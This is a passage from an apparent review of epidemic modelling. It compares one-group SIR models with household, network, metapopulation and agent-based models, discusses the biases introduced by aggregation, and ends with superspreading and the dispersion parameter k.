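where R_G is the average number of global infections per case and μ is the average size of an outbreak that spreads only through local contacts, including its first case. A large outbreak is possible if and only if R* is above 1. The result is exact in the limit of many households. The method also works when neighbourhoods overlap. For example, if people stand in a circle and infect each neighbour with probability p, μ is (1 + p)/(1 − p), or 3 when p is one half.

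When households differ in size, μ has to be averaged over people, not households, because a random contact is more likely to reach a large household. *Stochastic epidemic models*, a 2009 survey, makes this point in its account of the threshold. If half the households have one member and the other half have five, then five-sixths of the people live in the larger households.

For the town of couples, the same theory gives the final size. In half the couples the infection would pass between the partners, so a person escapes only if no outside infection reaches either of them. In the other half, only infections that reach the person directly matter. The share z who catch the disease therefore satisfies

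1 − z = ½e^(−0.8z) + ½e^(−1.6z),

and z is about 29%. A one-group model could count household infections as if they were ordinary random contacts, which would give each case 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 transmissions. It would then predict 42%, because it ignores the fact that a person who caught the disease from their partner has nobody left to infect at home.

If the modeller instead matches the growth per generation, the error goes in the other direction. A household's first case infects 0.8 new households one generation later, and a possible second case adds an average of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 one generation after that. The growth factor per generation, R0, satisfies 1 = 0.8/R0 + 0.4/R0², which gives about 1.15. A one-group model with this R0 predicts that 25% will catch the disease, slightly below the true 29%. The direction of the bias depends on how the modeller chose the parameters.

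The town has two reproduction numbers so far, 1.2 between households and 1.15 between individuals, and researchers have defined several more. In a one-group model, a single R0 determines whether an outbreak is possible, how many people to vaccinate and how many will catch the disease. *The epidemiological footprint of contact structures* (2023) notes that no single number yet does all three when there are two levels of mixing. Ball, Pellis and Trapman (2014), in *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures II*, prove that most of the proposed numbers cross 1 together but otherwise differ, and that their order is fixed. They also show that the standard rule of vaccinating a random share 1 − 1/R0 of people is not enough once some households have more than three members, and that estimating R0 from early growth while ignoring households usually makes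 it too high.

Ignoring groups can do the most damage in vaccination planning. Ball, Mollison and Scalia-Tomba consider groups of 1,000, such as schools, in which each case infects about three others locally and one globally. An infection that enters a group usually reaches most of it, so μ and R* are both about 900. If a programme vaccinates 80% of the population by covering whole groups, R* falls only to 180 and the disease still spreads easily between the unvaccinated groups. If it vaccinates 80% of each group, each case infects only 0.6 others locally, local outbreaks shrink to an average of 2.5 cases, and R* falls to 0.5. The second programme stops the disease with the same number of doses, but it would fail if coverage were only 50% in 1% of the groups. A model that recorded only national coverage could not distinguish these cases.

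Households often matter much less for total cases when there is no intervention. *Systematic selection between age and household structure* (Pellis, Cauchemez and colleagues, 2020) compared four models of a new infection in a population like Britain's. The fullest model had households and two age groups, adults and children. The others left out the households, the ages or both. The researchers treated the fullest model as the truth and gave the others the same R0. They also matched the ratio of adult to child cases and the amount of household transmission where a model could represent them. They then checked which models came within 5% of the true final size, peak height and peak time.

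Age groups were nearly always necessary with realistic contact patterns. Households were necessary only when they accounted for much of the transmission. Pellis and colleagues' rule of thumb uses the household secondary attack rate, the share of an infected person's household that goes on to catch the disease. A model needs households if this rate is at least (24 × R0 − 10)%, a threshold of 26% when R0 is 1.5 and 38% when R0 is 2. At higher values of R0, most people catch the disease anyway, so extra spread at home changes little.

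With early estimates for the 2009 influenza pandemic (an R0 of about 1.5 and a household attack rate of 10–13%), the full model gave a final size of 35%, the model with only age groups gave 34%, and the one-group model gave 58%. Leaving out households consistently made epidemics look slightly smaller and later, as in the town of couples when R0 was matched. The simpler models did even better when Pellis and colleagues briefly tested matching on growth rate instead of R0. The rule does not cover interventions, and it fits poorly when R0 is close to 1 or the household attack rate is above about 70%.

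### Contacts that last

Even outside their households, most people meet the same friends and colleagues repeatedly, but the SIR model treats every contact as new. Miller and colleagues point out that it therefore predicts the same epidemic of a sexually transmitted disease in a completely monogamous population as in one where people change partners often, if the average contact rate is the same.

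Suppose everyone has five lasting contacts, infects each at a rate τ of 0.6 while ill, and recovers at a rate γ of 1. The SIR model's R0 is 5 × 0.6/1 = 3. But a second transmission to the same person does nothing, so what counts is the chance of infecting a given contact at least once, τ/(τ + γ) = 0.375. One of the five contacts is also the person who passed the infection on and can't catch it again. That leaves 0.375 × 4 = 1.5, half the SIR figure. When people have different numbers of contacts k, the formula becomes

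R0 = [τ/(τ + γ)] × ⟨k² − k⟩/⟨k⟩.

If people swap contacts at the same rate as they recover, R0 in the five-contact example rises to about 2.1, and it approaches 3 as swaps become more frequent.

Two kinds of model can follow an epidemic through lasting contacts without representing every person. A pair approximation tracks the numbers of linked pairs as well as the numbers of people. Write [SI] for the number of links between a susceptible and an infected person, [SS] for pairs of susceptible people (counted once from each side), and [SSI] and [ISI] for chains of three. Then

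d[SI]/dt = τ[SSI] − τ[ISI] − τ[SI] − γ[SI].

New SI pairs appear when one member of an SS pair catches the disease from a third person. Existing pairs disappear when the susceptible member catches it, from a third person or from the partner, or when the infected member recovers. This equation is exact for averages, but it needs the number of chains of three, whose own equation needs chains of four, and so on. Modellers stop the sequence with a closure, a formula that estimates the larger structures from the smaller ones:

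[SSI] ≈ κ × [SS] × [SI]/[S].

The number κ is the average number of contacts a susceptible person reached by following a link has, not counting that link, divided by the average number of contacts of all susceptible people. It equals (n − 1)/n when everyone has n contacts.

Kiss, Kenah and Rempała (2022), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for exact closures of epidemic equations*, studied large random networks in which each person has a set number of contacts and the links are otherwise random. They showed that a closure with a constant κ is exact on these networks if and only if the numbers of contacts follow a Poisson, binomial or negative binomial distribution, because κ then stays constant as the number of susceptible people falls. The binomial case includes networks in which everyone has the same number of contacts. Danon and colleagues report that a survey of social contacts in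 eight European countries found numbers close to a negative binomial, so real contact numbers can come close to meeting this condition.

It fails for a population like the earlier one when 90% of people have one lasting contact and 10% have 11. κ starts at 2.75 and falls to about 1.04 by the time the infection has crossed a fifth of the links, because few well-connected people are still susceptible. In simulations reported by *Theoretical and numerical considerations of the assumptions behind triple closures* (2019), a closure that assumed Poisson contacts overestimated the epidemic in every case, while one based on the binomial did better on networks where everyone had the same number of contacts or one of two numbers.

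Edge-based compartmental models avoid the closure. Miller and colleagues track θ, the probability that a randomly chosen contact of a person has not yet passed the infection to them. Someone with k contacts is still susceptible only if none of the k has done so, which has probability θ^k. The susceptible share of the population is therefore Σ f(k)θ^k, where f(k) is the share of people with k contacts, and the model needs only one equation to find θ:

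dθ/dt = −τθ + τ × Σ k f(k)θ^(k−1)/⟨k⟩ + γ(1 − θ).

The equation follows from the chance that a contact is infected and has not yet transmitted, since only such contacts can reduce θ. This chance is θ minus the chance that the contact is still susceptible (the sum in the equation) and the chance that the contact recovered without transmitting (γ(1 − θ)/τ). Multiplying by −τ gives the equation. A single variable is enough for any distribution of contacts, including the 90% and 10% population for which the pair closure fails.

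Miller and colleagues tested the edge-based model against simulations of 500,000 people with an average of five contacts each, using the rates given above. The edge-based curves matched the simulations for all four contact distributions, and the SIR curve matched none. The final-size formula gives the share of people infected as 79% when everyone has five contacts, 76% for Poisson contacts, and 72% when half the people have two contacts and half have eight. The SIR model gives 94% in all three cases. More uneven contacts led to earlier peaks but generally to smaller epidemics.

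These equations are exact for large random networks once enough people are infected for random variation to average out. They assume that a person's contacts do not know each other. In a close group of friends, several infected members may expose the same person, so the disease spreads less than these equations predict. Pair approximations in their usual form have the same weakness.

### Predicting the error from the network

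Modellers may want to use what they know about a network to estimate a grouped model's error before running the full simulation. Gleeson, Melnik and colleagues (2010), in *Accuracy of Mean-Field Theory for Dynamics on Real-World Networks*, looked for a way to predict this error using 21 real networks. They simulated a disease that people can catch repeatedly and compared the long-run share infected with the prediction of a mean-field model that already grouped members by their number of links and allowed for which groups were linked to which. For each network, they set the infection rate so that the model predicted 50% infected.

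| Network | Average number of links | Average number of links of a neighbour | Overestimate of share infected, relative to the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users in Oklahoma | 102 | 186 | 1% |
| Internet, links between large networks | 4.0 | 474 | 3% |
| Scientists who wrote papers together | 8.9 | 20 | 8% |
| Users of an encryption program | 4.6 | 13 | 16% |
| Power grid of the western United States | 2.7 | 4.0 | 29% |

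The number of links that neighbours have is a better guide to these errors than the average number of links. The Internet and the encryption network have similar averages but very different errors. Mean-field models ignore that a person's infection makes their neighbours more likely to be infected. This omission matters a great deal when a neighbour has only two other links, but little when the neighbour has hundreds, because one person then hardly affects the neighbour's chance of infection.

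Real networks differ in many ways at once, so Gleeson and colleagues also built random networks without triangles or communities. Individuals in each network had five links on average, and the error was 7% when their neighbours averaged 11 links and 16% when their neighbours averaged five. This supports the explanation, although the measure worked less well for predicting how long disagreement lasts when individuals copy their neighbours' opinions. Adding pairs greatly improved the predictions for most networks, but not for a sparse artificial one full of triangles. When the researchers rewired that network to remove the triangles, the pair approximation worked well.

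Distance between people in the network also affects the error. *The effect of network structure on the dynamics of epidemic propagation* (Nagy, Horváth and Simon, 2026) compared a single equation for the whole population with 400 linked equations, one for each person's chance of being infected. Everyone had the same number of links, the disease started with one person, and people could catch it again. On random networks with ten links per person, the two models differed by an average of 0.1 percentage points of the population over the run. The average difference was 1.4 points with three links per person, and 32 points on a ring, where everyone has two.

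The error here also depends on how the links are arranged. Nagy and colleagues started from a grid with six links per person and gradually rewired it at random, keeping six links for everyone. As the rewiring reduced the mean distance between people (the average number of steps on the shortest path), the gap shrank roughly in proportion. On a ring or a long grid, the disease advances as a front, and infected people mostly have infected neighbours. The single equation assumes that infected people are scattered evenly, so it overestimates how fast the epidemic grows.

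The 400-equation model also treats neighbours' infections as independent, so the comparison leaves out the error that Gleeson and colleagues found most important. The tiny gap at ten links shows that averaging over people adds little error to that model. It doesn't show that a single equation would match a random simulation so closely. Nagy and colleagues also tried networks with two different numbers of links. When half the people had three links and half had nine, the single equation got both the course of the epidemic and the final level of infection wrong, and they conclude that each group needs its own equation.

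Both studies used diseases well above the threshold for spread, where about half the population is infected in the long run. Gleeson and colleagues warn that their results do not extend to the threshold itself. Even if these measures suggest that grouping people in a network is safe for estimating how many will be infected, it may therefore still be unsafe for predicting whether an outbreak can happen at all.

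The table gives the usual direction of error in a one-group model and the smallest change that corrects most of it.

| Feature of the population | Bias of a one-group model | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven contact rates | R0 too low if based on average contacts; too many cases if based on early growth | One group for each contact rate |
| People mostly meet others like themselves, for example by age | Usually too many cases for a given R0 | Several groups and a matrix of contacts between them |
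| Households or workplaces | Too many cases if local contacts count as random; slightly too few if R0 is matched | Household reproduction number and final-size equation; often none for total cases if little transmission is local |
| Few, lasting contacts | Spread too fast and too large | Counts of linked pairs, or the edge-based variable θ |
| Contacts who also know each other | Spread too fast, even in standard pair models | Treat each close cluster as a household |
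| Many steps between distant people | Growth too fast | A correction based on mean distance if everyone has equally many links; otherwise the full network |

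## The same epidemic simulated both ways

Several research groups have measured aggregation error by simulating the same disease in an agent-based model and a grouped model and comparing the results. Some found epidemic peaks only a few days apart, while others found curves that barely resembled each other. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in which outcomes the researchers compared and how they made the two models comparable.

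### One group against five networks

Rahmandad and Sterman simulated a disease among 200 people, two of whom had just caught it. Their grouped model was an SEIR model, which adds a compartment for exposed people (E), who have caught the disease but have no symptoms yet. In this version, they can already infect others. They have four contacts a day for an average of 15 days, with a 5% chance of transmission each time, so each causes 3 cases. They are then ill for another 15 days, with 1.25 contacts a day and a 6% chance of transmission, which adds 1.125 cases and brings R0 to 4.125.

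The agent-based model used the same figures but allowed contact only between people linked in a network. In the simplest of the five networks, everyone is linked to everyone else. In the other four, people have about ten links on average. A random network places links by chance, and a scale-free network gives a few hubs far more links than anyone else. On a ring, people are linked only to their five nearest neighbours on each side. A small-world network is a ring with 5% of the links redirected to random people.

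Rahmandad and Sterman ran each network with uniform people, who all had the same contact rate, and with varied people. Varied people with more links had more contacts, and some used their links up to seven times as often as others. The average contact rate always matched the grouped model's. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs for each combination, with uniform people first.

| Model | Share ever infected | Day of peak | Share ill at peak |
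|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped model | 98% | 48 | 27% |
| Agents, everyone linked | 97% / 90% | 50 / 45 | 29% / 27% |
| Agents, random network | 92% / 86% | 53 / 50 | 27% / 25% |
| Agents, scale-free network | 92% / 80% | 61 / 44 | 25% / 24% |
| Agents, small-world network | 92% / 83% | 87 / 84 | 18% / 17% |
| Agents, ring | 65% / 51% | 84 / 75 | 9% / 9% |

The grouped model's errors go in the directions that the theory of uneven contacts and clustering predicts, but their size depends heavily on which outcome is measured. In the small-world network with uniform people, the grouped model overestimates the share ever infected by only six percentage points, but its peak comes more than five weeks too early and is 50% too high.

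Rahmandad and Sterman nevertheless consider many of these differences unimportant in practice, because chance produces larger ones. In the scale-free network with varied people, the average peak comes on day 44, but 95% of runs peak between day 4 and day 75. A planner who knew everything about the population except who would meet whom would still have to prepare for that range, so an error of four days in the average hardly matters. The grouped model's peak day fell within the agent-based model's 95% range in all ten conditions, its peak height in all but the small-world and ring networks, and its final size in only three conditions.

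This is a reasonable test for someone preparing for a single outbreak, but it is lenient, because a grouped model passes more easily when the outbreak is less predictable. On the ring with uniform people, the grouped model's peak is 36 days too early on average and still passes. When Rahmandad and Sterman repeated the experiment with 800 people, the grouped model passed even though its peak came on day 57 and the ring's average peak came on day 154. An average error of this size would matter to someone choosing a policy for many outbreaks.

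The choice of R0 also brought the grouped model's results closer to the agent-based ones. With an R0 above 4, nearly everyone catches the disease in most networks, so the totals can't differ much. When Rahmandad and Sterman halved R0, the grouped model predicted that 81% would catch the disease. The agent-based average for uniform people was 25% in the small-world network and 13% on the ring, partly because many more outbreaks died out early. The grouped model's final size then fell outside the 95% range in seven of the ten conditions. When they doubled R0, every condition ended with at least 94% infected.

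### A good fit with the wrong parameters

During a real outbreak, modellers rarely know the contact rates and transmission probabilities, so they usually estimate them by adjusting a model until its curve matches the reported cases. Rahmandad and Sterman imitated this practice by treating 200 agent-based runs from each condition as real epidemics and fitting the grouped model to each one. The fitting procedure could change the transmission probabilities and the length of the exposed stage.

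The fitted curves matched the data very closely. The median R², a measure of how closely two curves match (1 is perfect), was at least 0.985 in every condition, even on the ring. But the estimated parameters were often far from the ones that had generated the data. In the scale-free network with varied people, the median estimate for the length of the exposed stage was 3.6 days, while the true average was 15.

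The final-size equation from the previous section shows why. Rearranged, it gives R0 = −ln(1 − z)/z, where z is the share of people who ever catch the disease. On the ring with uniform people, z averages 65%, which gives an R0 of about 1.6. The median fitted value was 1.61, although the contact rates and transmission probabilities multiply out to 4.125. A one-group model can reproduce a small epidemic only with a low R0, so the fitted value made the disease look less infectious when the network had limited its spread.

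To test whether the fitted models could predict a policy's effect as well as describe the epidemic, Rahmandad and Sterman reduced the contact rate as cases accumulated, from normal at two cases to 15% of normal at ten. They applied the same rule to the agents and to the fitted models.

| Population | Median R0 of the fitted model | Ever infected under the policy, agents | Ever infected under the policy, fitted model |
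|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked, uniform people | 4.2 | 22% | 21% |
| Everyone linked, varied people | 3.0 | 25% | 11% |
| Random network, varied people | 2.5 | 20% | 8% |
| Scale-free network, varied people | 2.3 | 25% | 6% |
| Small-world network, varied people | 2.5 | 12% | 8% |
| Ring, varied people | 1.4 | 10% | 5% |

The fitted model was right only for the population that met its assumptions. In the scale-free network with varied people, it predicted a quarter of the true number of cases. The original, unfitted grouped model predicted 19% in every row, which was closer to the true figure for that network. A model that fits an epidemic's past well can therefore still be wrong about the effect of an intervention.

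The main reason is probably that the fitted R0 is too low for the early weeks, when the policy takes effect. It is a compromise between those weeks, when well-connected people spread the disease quickly, and the later weeks, when most of them are immune. When the policy starts, many well-connected people have caught the disease but not yet recovered. The low R0 also makes the restrictions look stronger than they are. Cutting contacts to 15% reduces an R0 of 4.1 to about 0.6 but an R0 of 2.3 to 0.3, and the remaining chains of infection then die out much sooner. Rahmandad and Sterman think that chance differences between runs also contributed. They did not test whether a fitted model with more groups would do better.

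Even without any fitting, the choice of model can change a decision. The policy spares 79% of the population from infection in the original grouped model, 75% in the scale-free network with uniform people, and 59% in that network with varied people. If the restrictions cost 70% as much per resident as preventing one case is worth, they are worth imposing in the first two models but not in the third.

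Adding up case counts from different places can cause the same problem. Shen and Bourouiba (2025), in *Assessing bias in susceptible–infected–recovered estimation from aggregated epidemic data*, considered two isolated regions that each follow the SIR equations exactly, with the second outbreak starting later. They added the two curves, as a national health agency would, and estimated a single R0 from the total. If the delay is long, the total has two peaks and the modeller can see that something is wrong. If the delay is short, the total has one peak and can look like an ordinary epidemic, so a single SIR curve may fit it well but give an R0 that is too low or too high for the regions.

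This error is hardest to detect in mild epidemics. For two identical regions with an R0 of 1.17, the second outbreak can start as late as halfway to the first one's peak without producing a second peak in the total. These calculations had no noise or missing data, so better reporting would not remove the bias.

Bhora, Parag and colleagues, in *Evaluating Coarse-graining of the SIR Model Across Spatial Scales*, found a similar pattern in early COVID-19 data from the United States. Reproduction numbers estimated for whole states differed considerably from those for their counties, because the counties had their outbreaks at different times. In their simulated networks, aggregation preserved the parameters when people were well mixed, but not when the disease took time to travel.

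A modeller with only national totals can still allow for such delays. *A Low-Dimensional SIR Model for Epidemic Propagation in a Network* (Aronna, Bergonzi and Kofman, 2026) adds two compartments to the SIR model to represent whether the epidemic has yet to reach different regions, is active there or has passed. The extended model can produce long plateaus and repeated waves without representing any region separately. However, the fitted models above also matched the shape of the total and still gave misleading results, so the extended model would need to be tested separately on the effect of a policy.

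### Two countries divided into regions

To model a whole country, epidemiologists commonly use a metapopulation model, which links several groups, usually regions, and assumes even mixing only within each one. Few would treat the country as one evenly mixed group. Ajelli, Gonçalves and colleagues compared a metapopulation model with an agent-based model of Italy in *Comparing large-scale computational approaches to epidemic modeling* (2010).

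The agent-based model represented all 57 million residents and placed them in households, schools and workplaces according to census data. A third of transmission took place in households, a third in schools and workplaces, and the rest through random contacts that became less likely with distance. The metapopulation model divided Italy into 39 areas around airports, averaging about 1.5 million people each. It linked the areas using commuting and flight data, and split each area's residents into six age groups with different contact rates.

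Both models simulated the same influenza-like disease. People became infectious two days after infection and stayed infectious for three days, and a third of cases had no symptoms. The simulated pandemic began in Hanoi. The metapopulation model covered the whole world, so Ajelli and colleagues could record when infected travellers reached each Italian airport and feed the same arrivals into the agent-based model. They ran each model 50 times for each of three values of R0.

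The timing agreed closely. The epidemic most often peaked two to four days later in the metapopulation model than in the agent-based one. At an R0 of 1.5, its peak ranged from three days earlier to eight days later, and at 2.3 the range was slightly narrower. Maps of cases by municipality also looked alike.

The metapopulation model consistently predicted more cases. At an R0 of 1.5, its epidemic reached 36% of the population, compared with 26% in the agent-based model. At 2.3, the figures were 56% and 49%. Ajelli and colleagues describe the difference as 5 to 10%, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, the metapopulation model predicted 38% more cases than the agent-based model at the lower R0 and 14% more at the higher one. As in the network experiments, the choice of model mattered less when the disease was more infectious.

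The two models' results differed most for people aged 60 and over and were similar for those under 20. At an R0 of 1.5, the epidemic infected 28% of the older group in the metapopulation model and 16% in the agent-based model, a relative excess of 75%. At an R0 of 2.3, the figures were 49% and 35%. Ajelli and colleagues attribute this to older people's distinctive households and working habits, which a table of contact rates between age groups does not capture. For a disease that is most dangerous to older people, a moderate error in the national total could therefore accompany a much larger error in the forecast of hospital admissions.

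In southern Italy and on the islands, the grouped model's epidemic was ahead of the agent-based one, probably because the agent-based model had no explicit air travel within the country. It represented every person but had less information about how people moved over long distances. Ajelli and colleagues suspect that the true number of cases would lie between the two predictions, citing the models' convergence at high R0. But household structure matters less at high R0, so the convergence does not show which model is closer to the truth at low R0.

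### People who spread the disease but do not travel

In *The effects of local homogeneity assumptions in metapopulation models of infectious disease*, Zachreson, Chang and colleagues (2022) removed this complication by building the grouped model from the agent-based one. They started with about 23 million simulated Australians, counted how many travelled from each small census area to every other area for work or school, and used these counts to link the areas, so both models had the same travel data. They also matched the models' arrivals of infected travellers, R0 (2.23) and initial growth rate (32% a day).

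The two epidemics grew together for about 40 days. The epidemic in the metapopulation model then peaked much higher and ended too soon. Adding a compartment for people who are infected but not yet infectious hardly changed the result. Zachreson and colleagues conclude that grouping had removed two features of the agent-based epidemic.

One effect that the metapopulation model leaves out is the local depletion of susceptible people, for example within households. The model spreads the remaining susceptible people evenly over the area, so transmission stays too fast.

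The two models also differ in who travels. In the agent-based model, schoolchildren have many contacts that could transmit influenza, but they usually go to school near home. Adults have fewer such contacts and commute further. The metapopulation model doesn't separate the two groups, so in effect every traveler has average infectiousness and makes an average journey.

A small example shows how this creates an error even when both averages are right. Suppose half of an area's cases are children, who infect three others each, all of them locally. The other half are adults, who infect one other person each, with a 40% chance that this person lives elsewhere. The average case infects two people, and the average chance of an infection happening elsewhere, taken over cases, is 20%. Multiplying these averages gives 0.4 infections in other areas per case. The true number is half of 1 × 0.4, or 0.2,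 because the children contribute nothing. In general,

average of (c × m) = average of c × average of m + covariance of c and m,

where c is the number of people a case infects and m is the share of those infections that happen elsewhere. The covariance measures whether people with a high c also tend to have a high m. Here it is −0.2, and a model that uses only the averages leaves it out. If the adults were the ones who infected three others and the children infected one, the covariance would be +0.2, the true number would be 0.6, and the grouped model would make the disease travel too slowly. The error disappears only if infectiousness and travel are uncorrelated, or if the model puts the two kinds of people in separate groups.

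Zachreson and colleagues kept the areas whole and tried two corrections. The first imitates local depletion by multiplying the transmission rate by S^λ, where S is the share of an area's residents who are still susceptible. With λ at 0.6, transmission falls by a further third once half the residents have caught the disease. The second weakens the links between areas by keeping a fraction σ of all travellers at home.

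Neither correction was enough alone. The first lowered the peak but left the epidemic too short and too small. The second lengthened the epidemic and reproduced the agent-based model's two peaks, one in the large cities and a later one in smaller towns and rural areas, but it barely lowered the main peak. With both corrections applied, λ at 0.6 and σ at 0.9, the metapopulation model closely matched the agent-based model's early growth, its peak height and how much that height varied between runs, and its double-peaked shape. The main peak came slightly late, probably because σ also weakened links between districts of the same city, which should have stayed strong.

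A σ of 0.9 removes nine-tenths of the travel between areas, but not all of this correction concerns children. In the agent-based model, everyone spends half of each day among people in their home area, and 45% of people have no daytime contacts at all. The metapopulation model instead placed all contacts at people's daytime locations. Zachreson and colleagues calculate that correcting for time spent at home would by itself require a σ of about 0.65. They attribute the rest to the correlation between travel and contacts. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for example by making the simulated children travel as far as adults.

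The corrections also could not have helped a forecast, because Zachreson and colleagues chose λ and σ after seeing the whole agent-based epidemic. σ has no visible effect until after the first peak, so nobody could have estimated it in the early weeks, when governments have to decide what to do. A modeller who knew where children and adults lived could probably calculate a separate correction for each pair of areas, but Zachreson and colleagues leave this for future work.

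### Misinformation as an infection

The comparison least favourable to grouping concerns the spread of false information rather than a disease. *Understanding the mechanisms of infodemics* (Berceanu, Bertolotti and colleagues, 2025) treated belief in false information as an infection and compared six standard compartmental models with agent-based versions of them. The agents moved around a grid in search of information, and an infected agent could pass a false belief to the nearest susceptible agent within range. A more elaborate version also let agents pick up false information from simulated media and divided them into two groups that believed only their own members.

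In more than 11,000 experiments, Berceanu and colleagues found low equivalence overall, though it varied widely between models. For the simpler agents, in a population of 150, the average correlation between the two curves of infected individuals was 0.91 in the SEIR model but only 0.21 in the SIS model, in which people who recover become susceptible again.

These results do not isolate the effect of grouping, because the two kinds of model used the same parameter values but may have had different R0s. In the equations, β is the transmission rate under even mixing, whereas in the agent-based model it governs transmission between an agent and a susceptible neighbour nearby. Berceanu and colleagues adjusted β for the size of the population and the grid but, unlike the Italian and Australian studies, did not match R0 or early growth. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from simulating epidemics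 of different strength.

Berceanu and colleagues also compared the models with survey data, collected over 36 weeks, on whether Romanians would accept a COVID-19 vaccine. Their abstract reports a correlation with the data of 0.872 for the elaborate agent-based model and −0.067 for the equations. But they got the second figure by running the equations with β and the recovery rate from the fitted agent-based model. When they fitted the equations separately, the correlation rose to 0.714. The agent-based model still did better, but it had 11 adjustable parameters, compared with three for the equations, and only 19 data points to match.

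The agent-based model still has the advantage of reproducing a swing in opinion around weeks 18 to 22, when cases were rising sharply in Romania. An SIS equation with constant rates can't do this, because its curve can only rise or fall steadily towards a final level. The media and social groups in the agent-based model may explain the swing, but they are additional mechanisms that a grouped model could also include in some form.

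### Why the verdicts differ

Two models of the same epidemic tend to agree on whatever researchers matched in advance. Ajelli and colleagues calculated the agent-based model's R0 from its early growth, so giving both models the same R0 gave them nearly the same growth rate, which makes their close agreement on the peak date less surprising. Rahmandad and Sterman matched contact rates and transmission probabilities instead, so the growth rate could still vary with the network, and the two models' peak dates differed by weeks in the more clustered networks. Refitting brings the curves back together but introduces error into the parameters, which becomes apparent only when somebody changes a policy.

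Within a single study, the choice of outcome can reverse the conclusion about how well the two simulations match. In the misinformation experiments with an SIR model and the simpler agents, the typical error, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, was 0.01 for the number of people infected and 0.25 for the number still susceptible. The error for infections is probably so low because both outbreaks were over for most of the 2,000 simulated steps, so both counts were zero. The error for susceptible people reflects a lasting difference in how many people had ever been infected.

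Smaller groups help only if they separate people who differ in ways that affect the outcome. Ajelli and colleagues also tried modeling Italy as a single population, which reproduced neither the variation in the epidemic's course nor its final size, so dividing the country helped. But the Australian areas were far smaller than the Italian ones, and the grouped model still overestimated the peak. A model with smaller areas can still mix households together and average children with adults.

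How quickly people mix within a group can matter more than the group's size. *Interacting particle models on the impact of spatially heterogeneous human behavioral factors* compares compartmental equations with a simulation of agents moving around a map. The equations overestimated the peak when agents moved slowly but agreed well with the simulation when they moved fast, which suggests that local movement rather than a small population caused the error. *The coupled spread of information and potential-driven motion in evacuating agent populations* (2026) simulates information spreading through an evacuating crowd. Crowding keeps people next to the same neighbours, which violates the assumption of even mixing in the compartmental equations derived from that simulation.

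Zachreson and colleagues cite the Italian study as evidence that the mismatch grows with R0, but its results show the reverse. In both the Italian and the network comparisons, the error in final size was largest for diseases only moderately above the threshold for spread.

### What two simulations cannot settle

A comparison between two models treats the more detailed one as the truth, or at least as a reference, even though it also rests on assumptions. The Italian study shows that the more detailed model can also have poorer data. Ajelli and colleagues did not compare their models with a real pandemic, because uncertainty about reporting and about the disease would have obscured the differences between the models.

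Agreement can also come from assumptions that both models share. *A Systematic Review of Spatial Epidemiological Modeling Approaches* points out that agents often follow the rules of a compartmental model, and that the result can be nearly equivalent to a compartmental model with regions and chance events. If two such models agree, both may be wrong in the same way about how the disease progresses or how people behave.

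These studies also provide little evidence about rare events or targeted policies. An event that occurs in 1% of epidemics has about a 60% chance of not appearing in any of the 50 Italian runs. Neither national study simulated an intervention, and the network experiments reduced contacts equally for everybody, so none of the three studies measured how grouping changes the estimated effect of a policy aimed at particular people, such as vaccinating those with the most contacts.

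Behaviour may be the most important omission. In Rahmandad and Sterman's grouped model, letting contacts fall as cases rose cut the share ever infected from 98% to 19%. At the same R0, changing the network and the variation between people never brought the average share below 51%. The fall in contacts could represent government restrictions or people's own caution. Two models that both omit it could agree almost perfectly with each other and still overestimate the share infected in a real epidemic by a factor of five.

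## Real outbreaks: a few people cause most transmission

Records from real outbreaks show how uneven transmission is, whereas simulated epidemics contain only the differences between people that modellers put into them. Most people who catch a disease such as SARS or COVID-19 infect nobody, while a small minority infect many others. When an infection first reaches a town, this unevenness can affect whether an outbreak follows as much as the average number of people each case infects does.

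### Counting cases per person

Contact tracers ask a patient whom they met while infectious, then test or monitor those people to see who falls ill. Repeating this for many patients gives a distribution of how many people each one infected. *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2* (McKee, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compiled data on 9,883 such patients from published studies, nearly all from 2020. Of these patients, 67% infected nobody, 17% infected one person, and 3% infected more than five. A fitness instructor in Hong Kong infected 101 people.

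Patients infected an average of 0.88 other people. If all patients had been equally likely to transmit, the number each infected would have followed a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent chance events. About 41% of patients would then have infected nobody, and only about three patients would have infected more than five others, but 287 actually did.

Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, described such data with a negative binomial distribution. This assumes that each person has their own expected number of infections, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean R, and that chance then determines the actual number. The variance of the actual number is

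R + R²/k,

where k is the dispersion parameter. A small k means that a few people cause most transmission. As k becomes very large, the second term disappears and the distribution becomes Poisson. The stochastic SIR model has a k of 1, because its random recovery times leave some people infectious for much longer than others.

For the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore, Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues estimated k at 0.16. *Superspreading and heterogeneity in transmission of SARS, MERS, and COVID-19* (Wang and colleagues, 2021) reviews later SARS estimates, which range from 0.12 to 0.20. For COVID-19, McKee and colleagues estimated k at 0.27. *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic* (Wegehaupt, Endo and Vassall, 2023) reports estimates from 28 studies, ranging from 0.04 to 2.97 with a median of 0.31. The pooled estimate was 0.41 (95%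 confidence interval 0.23 to 0.60). The estimate of k was below 1 in all but two of the studies.

Epidemiologists often summarise this unevenness with a "20/80 rule", under which 20% of cases cause 80% of transmission. The counts in McKee and colleagues' data imply that the top 20% caused about 85%. Some of this concentration is due to chance. If patients had been identical, each infecting 0.88 people on average, the top 20% would still have caused about 54% of transmission.

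### Whether one case starts an outbreak

Suppose one infected person arrives in a large town where everyone is susceptible. As before, let q be the probability that the chain of infection dies out. If the person infects n others, all n of their chains must die out, which has probability qⁿ. Averaging qⁿ over the negative binomial distribution gives

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k).

When R is above 1, the relevant solution is the value of q below 1. A modeller can find it by starting with q = 0 and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side. With R = 2 and k = 0.1, the first step gives 74%, the chance that the first person infects nobody. The second gives 83%, the chance that the chain has ended by the second generation, and the results settle at 89%.

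| Dispersion parameter k, with R = 2 | First person infects nobody | Chain dies out | Average size of surviving outbreaks, relative to the deterministic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (everyone transmits alike) | 14% | 20% | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 2 times |
| 0.27 | 56% | 76% | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 74% | 89% | 9 times |

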